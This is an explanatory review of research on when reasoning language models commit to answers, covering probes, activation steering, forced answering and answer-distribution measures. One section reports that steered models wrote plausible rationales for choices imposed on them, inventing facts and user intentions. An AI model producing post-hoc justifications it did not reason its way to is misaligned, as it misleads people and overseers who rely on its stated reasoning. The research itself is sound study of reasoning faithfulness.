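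The averages don't fully fit this explanation, because reasoning helped about as much on the sports questions, where the probe still did well. Gemma 2 2B, the smaller Gemma model, gained nothing from reasoning on logical deduction, but its probe scored only 0.69 there. A low score can also mean the answer depends partly on chance, since no probe can predict which tokens the software will sample.

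The same method also predicts choices of action. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran tool-calling experiments on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of available tools, which could be empty. A probe applied just before the first token of reasoning predicted the model's choice with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

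The probe's accuracy then fell, reaching its lowest point about 5% of the way through the trace, and climbed back to nearly 100% by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the start of reasoning introduces uncertainty. But traces tend to open with stock phrases, and a token partway through one may contain less information about the final choice than the last token of the prompt does. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

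### Pushing the model towards the other answer

Both teams also used activation steering to test whether the models rely on the information the probes detect. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the opposite answer at every token it generated. As a control, they pushed the activations in random directions.

Pushing the model along the probe's direction changed more answers than pushing it along random directions, for every model and task. As the random pushes grew stronger, the share of answers they changed levelled off near 50%, as it would if the model were guessing. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, because random pushes disturbed them less.

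Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering vector in the same way, from tool-calling and non-tool-calling prompts. These are the shares of 100 held-out choices that changed under the strongest steering:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards calling a tool | Pushed away from calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
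| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A control vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, changed no choices, so the effect is specific to the tool-calling direction. The effect also varies a great deal, and most of GLM-Z1-9B's choices stayed the same on one of the two benchmarks.

Both teams kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so neither experiment shows that the state before the first token fixed the outcome. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may come from pushing directly on the tokens of the final answer. The tool-calling results also suggest that the reasoning trace matters. Steering towards a tool call on When2Call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices when it reasoned first, but 29% when it answered directly. If the choice were already fixed, reasoning should not make it easier to change. A longer output gives the vector more tokens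 to act on, and the model then conditions on each altered sentence.

Steered models often wrote reasons for the choice the researchers had imposed. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same problem but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models as judges to compare the steered traces with the originals. In 53 of the 58 When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool and the judges agreed, the steered trace contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call.

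Steering the model away from a tool call had a different effect, and most of the choices that changed came with hedging. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one straight away. Under steering, its reasoning went on at length about whether the city name needed a state after it, and it ended by asking the user for more information.

Cox and colleagues found two faults in their steered traces. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and reasoned correctly from it. At other times it gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. One trace stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the claim that they were. In a sample of 200 steered errors, their judge model found 47 traces with only the first fault, 40 with only the second and 108 with both. The large number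 with both suggests that strong steering often damaged the model's reasoning in general, as well as redirecting it.

These traces show that a model can write a plausible defence of a choice it did not reach by reasoning. Steering cannot show how often a model does this when it is not being steered.

### Interrupting the reasoning

In the forced-answering experiments by Datta and colleagues, A₀ is the answer before any reasoning, and A₁ to Aₙ are the answers after each sentence of the trace. They define the last switch as:

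t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁

If the answer never changes, t* is −1. Suppose the answers to a multiple-choice question run C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The last change comes between A₃ and A₄, so t* is 3, and everything after the fourth sentence counts as written after the decision. Brief detours such as the single B were common, and the researchers also calculated smoothed results that ignore them.

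For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last switch. Both averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the smoothed results:

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice question | 67% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 |
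| Mathematics problem with a numeric answer | 24% | 1,193 |

The 32% therefore depends on the mix of tasks. With mathematics problems alone, it would have been 76%. The 760-token figure matches a simple average over the four tasks and appears to include only queries in which the answer changed. In the tool-choice task, that would be about a dozen queries out of 1,000. Without the smoothing, the average falls to about 550 tokens.

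The loss of accuracy from skipping the reasoning follows the same order. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-4B before it had written any reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by about 60 on the mathematics problems. When they instead stopped it once a probe indicated that the answer had stabilised, it used about 500 fewer tokens per query and lost less than two points of accuracy.

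A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning without knowing the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Datta and colleagues found that the answer never changed in 39% of traces, before smoothing. Overall accuracy was only 5.2%, so more than 85% of those stable answers must have been wrong. In those wrong cases, the reasoning may have failed to improve on a first guess.

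Forecasting questions are hard in another way, because nobody knows the answers when the model predicts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the forced answers of a forecasting model called EF-32B with the answer it most often gave after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two later sets. The model also stated about the same confidence with and without reasoning. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly concentrates probability on a candidate answer that was already the most likely.

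Reasoning changed this model's answer on about a third of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, so the changes that helped must have only slightly outnumbered those that hurt. This is good evidence that reasoning added little on these questions. It is weaker evidence that the answers were settled before reasoning began, because about a third of them changed.

Removing the reasoning can also produce results that conflict with a probe's. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. One exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where 52% changed even though the probe had an AUC of 0.96. On logical deduction, where the probes did worst, at most 20% of the answers changed for every model.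 The worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning, which may have helped. The models may also have had some of these answers early, in a form that a simple probe could not read.

### Arithmetic, with and without repeated sums

Chains of small sums are a useful test because the researcher knows which steps the answer requires. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". One step gives B and a second gives A. Two versions of the same project used such problems to study when language models work out each value, but reached different conclusions.

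The first version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reported that models solve one-step parts of a problem before they begin to write, and the rest during the reasoning. The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models work out even the one-step parts during the reasoning. Both versions used nine open models with 3 to 34 billion weights, and a separate probe for every layer, token position and variable, trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000.

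The main change in the published version is that no calculation appears in both the training and test problems. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single digits have a single-digit answer, so 10,000 training problems without this restriction would include practically all of them. A probe could then learn that the activations for "2 + 3" go with the label 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. The table shows the best accuracy that any probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached before the reasoning began. The unneeded value comes from a version of the problem with an extra calculation that doesn't affect the answer.

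| Value | 2024 preprint | 2026 published version |
|---|---|---|
| B, one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, one step but not needed | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The changed result for the unneeded value also led Kudo and colleagues to reverse their interpretation. In the preprint, they took the high score as a sign that models work out every value by brute force and ignore the ones they don't need. In the published version, the score was low and stayed low during the reasoning, which they took as a sign that models save computation by not working out such values.

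The second design is clearly the better test, but even there the activations seem to contain partial information about B, the result of a single sum, before the models write. With ten possible digits, 50.5% is well above chance, and the figure for Qwen2.5-32B was 67.4%. There is little sign of similar information about the two-step value. Five of the nine models had exactly the same score on it, 17.8%, which is what we would expect if their probes had learned only to guess the most common digit. Once the models had written out the steps, the probes could read both values almost perfectly.

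The two versions agree better in their experiments with activation patching, which copies activations from one problem into the model's processing of another. In the preprint, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations for B's equation in the prompt with those from a problem where B had a different value. When Qwen2.5-7B then wrote its own steps, its final answer changed to match the other problem every time, but when the researchers kept the original steps in place, the answer never changed. In the published version, they always kept the written steps fixed. Changing the activations in the prompt then had little effect on the final answer, while changing those in the most recent relevant steps had a large one. What the model computes while reading the problem therefore seems to affect the final answer mainly through the text it goes on to write.

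A broader study of planning, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026), had a similar result. It used activations during a reasoning trace to predict features of what comes later, and found that models planned precisely only a short way ahead. A model's activations could still contain rough information about where its reasoning will end, as the partial information about B suggests.

### What the prompt alone gives away

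The arithmetic results show that a probe can do some of the computation that researchers credit to the model. The wording of a prompt may also be enough to predict the answer. Mendi and Bent (2026) controlled for this in *Why2Speak* by comparing their probe with a classifier given only the text.

The task was to decide whether an assistant following a group conversation should speak now or stay silent. The conversations were synthetic, and in about 13% of cases there was a good reason to speak, such as a factual error that needed correcting. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, a probe of the activations before the first token of the trace predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. The text-only classifier reached 0.631, and the margins of error overlapped. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, though by then the activations also reflected all the reasoning about the decision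 in the trace.

Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a copy of the model to give its decision directly. At the same position in the prompt, a probe on this version had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. Since the probe could find an early decision when there was one, its failure on the reasoning model is stronger evidence that that model had not yet decided.

A text-only baseline would help check the tool-calling results too. The prompt often makes it obvious whether any of the listed tools fits the request, especially if the list is empty. A probe could succeed by detecting this fit, even if the model hasn't chosen anything yet. The steering results make it more likely that the model uses this information, but they don't show that it has already chosen.

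Mendi and Bent also found a problem with forced answering. Without any reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B chose to speak in nearly every conversation, including 99% of those where silence was right. Its immediate answer was more a default than a judgement about the conversation. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect of cutting came from disrupting the usual format of the reasoning and pushing the model back towards its default.

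When the researchers kept the first half of the real reasoning, the model's decisions moved back towards those it made with its full trace. The content of the reasoning therefore had its own effect, which they describe as modest but reliable. Similarly, if a forced answer differs from the final one, some of the difference may come from the interruption itself rather than from the missing reasoning.

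### How difficulty and model type sort the results

Comparing studies that use different models and methods can't isolate the effect of task difficulty, but Boppana and colleagues tested the same two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on both easier and harder questions. The easier questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually require several steps of reasoning.

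Simple probes that read one token at a time performed no better than chance on these long traces, so the researchers used probes that learn which tokens to weight most. They compared these probes with a monitor, another language model that read the trace so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one. On MMLU, the probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started much lower and improved gradually.

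They measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. A gap near zero means that the answer became readable in the activations and in the text at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so easy and hard questions still differed, but by less.

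Easy tests still contained some questions that the model worked out as it wrote. The probe on DeepSeek-R1 was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout 215 of 522 MMLU traces (41%). In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. In another trace, the model leaned towards an answer that was right for Python 2, then identified the question as one about Python 3 and corrected itself. The probe's reading changed at about the same point. Reconsideration or backtracking was about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was not confident throughout.

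Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU questions on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the largest model, the probe could read the answer almost at once. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights behaved much like one another, so the trend with size is uneven.

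The effect of model type is harder to isolate. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on only one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on the anachronism task. On the other tasks, it was considerably lower than in the instruction-tuned models. Steering along the probe's direction changed hardly any more answers than random steering did, even on the anachronism task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on the text of its reasoning.

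That is plausible, but one failed steering experiment is weak evidence for it. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought this design required a different technique, but their probes could still predict its tool choices before it began to reason. Using forced answering, Datta and colleagues found that, after smoothing, the model at its high reasoning setting kept the same tool from start to finish in 96% of queries but the same numeric answer in only 15%. A reasoning model can therefore have some answers ready before it starts, depending largely on the task.

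Mendi and Bent provide the clearest evidence that model type has an effect, because they held the task constant and started from a single model. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer directly, its decision was almost perfectly readable from the prompt, whereas the original model, which reasoned first, showed little sign of a decision at the same point. The two versions differed both in their training and in whether they reasoned, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

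The results suggest that a model is most likely to have an answer early when it can recall the answer or match the request to one of a few listed options, and when training has taught it to answer at once. It is least likely to have one when each step depends on the result of the previous step. Some results don't fit this pattern well. For example, a probe could read the sports answers, but those answers changed without the reasoning.

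The largest models in these studies, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, date from 2025. Current leading systems may well have ready answers to many questions that those models had to work through. If so, a benchmark that requires reasoning from one generation of models could mostly test recall in the next, and a study that used the same questions on both would find that the newer models more often settle on an answer before they start reasoning.

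## Does a readable answer mean a decision has been made?

When a probe can read a model's coming answer from its activations, the model has already decided only if several conditions hold. The probe must be using information in the activations rather than patterns it memorised in training. The activations must contain more than anyone could work out from the words of the prompt. The probe must be detecting the final answer itself rather than something that often coincides with it, and the model must go on to use that information. Finally, the answer must be stable enough that further reasoning won't change it.

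In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on two models, each with eight billion weights, as they solved competition mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, the probes predicted with an average AUC of 0.84 whether the eventual answer would be correct. David concludes that reasoning models assess their own chances of success within a few tokens.

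But half of the problems came from the easiest levels of the benchmark and half from the hardest. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a classifier given only which half a problem came from would have an AUC of about 0.77. Within each half, the probe's AUC was 0.77 and 0.72, so it detected more than the split between easy and hard. It could have detected finer differences in difficulty that show in the wording of the problems. David compared the probe with the length of the trace and the model's uncertainty about the next token, but not with a classifier given the problem's text.

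### The final answer or the next word

Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a successful probe could be detecting either the next word or the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by probing at moments when a model was about to name a wrong candidate. They call this emission-controlled dual-target probing.

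Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to choose among several candidates. In each correct trace, they found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before it had named the right one, and took the activations from the token just before. They trained two probes of the same design on these activations. One had to read the candidate about to appear and the other had to read the final answer. They then compared how far each probe exceeded chance:

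emission gap = (next-candidate accuracy − chance) − (final-answer accuracy − chance)

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 points |

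The evidence in the last row is weaker. Only 61 logical deduction traces met the original condition, so the researchers also used places where the model had already named the right answer.

On DecisionDepth, a probe could read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 18.2%, about chance. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who measured only at the peak could easily conclude that the model had already settled on an answer when the probe was only detecting the next word.

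This doesn't show that earlier studies made that mistake. Han and colleagues trained the two probes separately, so they established that a misleading signal exists. They say nobody has tested whether it explains other successful answer probes. DecisionDepth also favors their argument, because Qwen3.5-4B may not have worked out the answer when it first names a wrong candidate. A probe on the model's activations before any reasoning also did no better than chance.

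### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. This time the probe could use the whole trace so far, as in Boppana and colleagues' experiments. They applied it at every point where the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the model's final choice.

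Both the final answer and the next letter were readable on these 467 questions, but the final answer was much more readable. At one of the two layers tested, the probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points on the final answer and by 23.0 on the next letter. The gap was nearly the same at the other layer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions. It also beat the baseline by 40.2 points before the trace had mentioned any option letter.

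The final answer is easier to predict than the next letter because it stays the same throughout a trace, while the next letter keeps changing. Even a predictor that always guessed the best single letter for each question would be right about the next letter only 57.7% of the time. The size of the difference is therefore weak evidence of how much information the activations hold about each target.

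Han and colleagues cannot say what reversed the order, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together. They tried to separate the effects of model and task by testing two models on both tasks with one method, but the next-candidate probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order as Qwen3-8B at one layer. That suggests the model was not the cause, but the researchers treat this run as exploratory because they wrote its rules after some initial training checks failed. A simple explanation would be that models can recall many MMLU answers immediately but have to work out the DecisionDepth ones. This fits other probing results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

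### Controls and the errors they catch

A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task that gives each word a random label. The label stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly a probe can encode the labels using the activations.

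Han and colleagues tested the effect of probe capacity by training four increasingly powerful probes on activations from before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to chance. The largest probe's high training accuracy was therefore not evidence that it had found the answer.

Training the probe on randomly shuffled labels checks for a different error. Its accuracy should then fall to chance. In one of Han's experiments, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a probe trained on shuffled next-option labels still scored 42.6%, where chance was 33.3%. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some labels much more common than others. The probe trained on the correct labels scored 79.4%, so uneven labels could not explain the whole result, but Han and colleagues left this experiment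 out of their main evidence because the control had failed.

Comparing a probe with a baseline trained on the input text shows when the probe only detects what is obvious from the prompt. Mendi and Bent found this when they tried to predict whether an assistant would speak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. Across all questions, a probe beat the best prompt-based baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, and on questions about obscure facts it did 2.5 points worse.

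Some probes do pass this test. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used traces with no stated answer in their first 48 tokens. A probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.758. A classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The opposite error is to conclude from a failed probe that the information is absent. Han and colleagues guarded against this by adding a representation of the right answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations and retraining the probe. Its accuracy on the final answer was 97.5% with the planted signal at full strength, 31.7% at one tenth and 24.9% at about one thirtieth, compared with 22.1% with no planted signal. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this kind, but it might still miss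 an answer that the model represents differently.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may read information that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation that covered the objects, but changing those parts did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, changing them did affect it, although a probe could read little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a language model, too, the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

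Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention and a check that the intervention works. As a check, Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate at the point where it states its answer, because steering should work there. The steering changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the method.

In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the model's activations just before it named one candidate with activations from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This suggests that what the model is about to write can differ from what it will conclude, though replacing activations at that point was bound to affect the next word.

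*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether an intervention will produce the right answer. The intervention copies activations from a reasoning trace into a run in which the model answers directly. Copying them produced the right answer for an average of 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe therefore learns to pick out activations that can change an answer, which comes closer to showing whether the model uses the information than predicting the answer itself does.

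### What forced answering measures

Forced answering needs no probe, but a forced answer doesn't establish that the model has made a decision either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes giving the right answer when asked partway through from continuing to give it at every later point, and a single forced answer can show only the first.

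A forced answer may not even show what the model would have said without the interruption. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) stopped two small reasoning models at the same points on mathematics problems and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Early forced answers therefore depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

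A model can give the same forced answer repeatedly before it has settled on that answer. On one question, a model gave 37 in ten consecutive forced answers but reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to finish. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which a model had repeated a wrong answer in this way. They judged that its reasoning had not yet converged on that answer in 56.7% of cases, and that it had settled on the error in only 24.6%. They attributed the rest to the format of the forced reply.

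*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) compares forced answers with free continuations, in which the model carries on reasoning from the same point. When forced to answer after the first 10% of its reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B was right on 34% of a set of mathematics problems. But on 70% of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations from that point reached the right answer. Wang and Zhu conclude that models have the answer before they can state it.

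The paper's own examples suggest a simpler explanation, that the model had not yet finished the calculation. When forced to answer 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which equals −50, the model gave 50. On another problem, it gave an intermediate value. All eight free continuations were right in both cases, but they also gave the model time to finish the calculation. A correct answer after more reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the answer before that reasoning.

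Forcing a model to answer can also fail to stop its reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that normally ends a reasoning trace and checked whether the model later wrote the marker again, often after more reasoning. With one method of choosing where to stop, the model repeated the marker in an average of 33.9% of responses for QwQ-32B but only 1.3% for Qwen3-14B. Boppana and colleagues avoided this by supplying the start of the answer and letting the model write only one more token.

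The result also depends on which model reads the unfinished trace. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stopped seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, after 1,500 tokens. When the models were cut short and forced to answer, they were right 56.4% of the time. Jev, a separate model that picks from a list of options without writing anything, was right 64.8% of the time when given the same text. Part of Jev's lead may come from its own knowledge, because it also did much better than the reasoning models when each had only the question.

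Recording only the most likely answer hides how close the other answers were in probability. If option C rises from 51% to 99%, the recorded answer stays the same, but if there are only two options and C falls from 51% to 49%, the recorded answer changes. Datta and colleagues recorded the most likely answer on multiple-choice and numeric questions and found about three brief flips per trace. Some of these could be small shifts between answers with nearly equal probabilities.

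Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, keep the probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate how likely the model is to continue with each of two specified phrases at every point in its response:

δ = log P("yes" phrase) − log P("no" phrase)

Zhang and colleagues say the model has committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% against 12%, and the other answer does not take the lead from then until the model answers. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct met this condition an average of 17 to 31 tokens before it gave its answer. Activation steering could shift δ but did not reliably change the model's written answer. The measure also depends on the phrases chosen, so Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as the model's belief in general.

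They also point out a problem with tests that let the model continue. If the software always picks the most probable token, restarting from any point in a trace reproduces the rest exactly, so the answer never changes, but only because the procedure allows no variation.

### Following the whole distribution

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by sampling. They stop a trace every 16 tokens, generate 16 random continuations from each stopping point and tally the final answers. The tallies estimate P(answer | prompt, trace so far), which is the same kind of sum over traces as before, but with the opening of the trace fixed. The sequence of these estimates is the answer-distribution trajectory. Macar and colleagues had used similar resampling to measure how much individual sentences affect a decision.

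The trajectory supports several measures:

- Effective support is the number of answers still in contention, calculated as e raised to the entropy of the distribution. It is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 2 when two answers are equally likely.
- Switches count how often the leading answer changes.
- Path length adds up the probability that moves between answers from each checkpoint to the next.
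- Directness is the difference between the first and last distributions divided by the path length.
- Commitment time is the point from which one answer keeps at least a chosen share of the probability, here 80%, until the end.

In this invented example, a question has two possible answers, 24 and 36, and the researcher checks two traces at five equally spaced points:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
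| Probability of 24 | 90%, 85%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 10%, 15%, 90%, 90%, 90% |
| Average effective support | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Switches | 0 | 1 |
| Path length | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Directness | 0 | 1 |
| Commitment time | at the start | halfway |

Both traces end with the same answer, and the model is equally uncertain at every checkpoint. They would look identical in a record of only the final answer and the uncertainty, even though the second trace reversed the outcome.

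Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues applied these measures to sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion weights, using three sets of math problems and one set of science questions. Models with similar accuracy often reached their answers in different ways. In some traces that ended in errors, the right answer never led, while in others it led at first but was overtaken. In six matched pairs, the instruction-tuned model considered fewer answers, switched less often and committed earlier than its base model. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delayed commitment.

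Commitment time also varied more among traces from the same model and benchmark than between models or between benchmarks. An average such as "this model decides a third of the way through" would therefore describe few of the model's traces well. But the researchers sampled only one trace per question, so this variation includes differences between questions as well as chance.

Estimates from sixteen continuations are also noisy. If two answers stayed equally likely, two successive estimates would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average, which adds to the path length and can create false switches. More samples would reduce the noise, but the method already takes a lot of computation. A 600-token trace, the longest allowed, has 39 checkpoints and needs 624 continuations.

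The term "commitment" can mislead here too, because every continuation includes the reasoning still to come. If a model reliably multiplies large numbers when it writes out the steps, nearly all continuations from the bare question will end in the right product, so its commitment time is zero even though it has not yet done the multiplication. If forced to answer then, it would probably get the product wrong. When free continuations agree from the start but forced answers are wrong, the outcome is predictable, but the model still has to work out the answer. If the forced answers are also right, the model is much more likely to have had the answer before it began.

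## How the first words of a reasoning trace affect the rest

Even if a model has no answer ready when it starts to write, its first few words can make one outcome much more likely than another. Every later token depends on them, so two traces that differ by one early word can end up with different methods, lengths and answers.

### How a small difference grows

Rounding errors are a clean test of this because they are unrelated to a problem's content. Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. Changing the number of processors, or how many questions they handle at once, changes the order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 such setups and always took the most probable token, which in theory should produce identical text every time. At one point in a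 trace, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs produced different text from that point on.

One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Across the setups, its accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, or about three problems. Its response length on a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, neither accuracy nor response length varied.

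Many of these divergences are harmless. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in the two formats only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same test results 98% of the time. However, switching formats changed whether the model got the right final answer on 19% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

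Random sampling gives a trace far more chances to diverge than rounding does. If each of 200 tokens had a 1% chance of sending the trace towards a different outcome, the chance that none did would be 0.99^200, or about 13%.

### Swapping the first token

Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 nearly always open their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". Traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average, but this might be because a model writes "Okay" more often on harder problems. To test this, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, made three of these models start their reasoning on every question with each of the four words in turn. The difference in length remained, so the opening word itself affects length. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) had already reported that forcing a trace to start with "To" produced short,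 direct reasoning.

The obvious explanation is that "Okay" makes the second sentence more hesitant, which makes the third more hesitant too. To test this, Liu and colleagues stopped traces after 200 tokens, changed only the first token and let the model continue. The table shows how much reasoning the models wrote after that point and how often they got the right answer. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

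| Model and problems | Change to the first token | Remaining tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,019 → 483 | 94.8% → 93.7% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" | 1,348 → 683 | 89.0% → 86.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
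| Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | "To" or "First" to "Okay" | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

The first word therefore affects the rest of the trace independently of the early text it leads to. On the school problems, the smallest model lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, but its remaining reasoning was more than two-thirds shorter. On the competition problems, where checking is more useful, changing one existing word to "Okay" raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points.

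The edited traces can read oddly, such as one that began "First, so I need to figure out", which the model would be unlikely to write by itself. Disruption from odd wording would not easily explain why one swap shortened the traces and the reverse swap lengthened them. The effect was weaker on programming problems, where changing the first token to "To" or "First" after 200 tokens shortened the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%.

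### How the influence lasts

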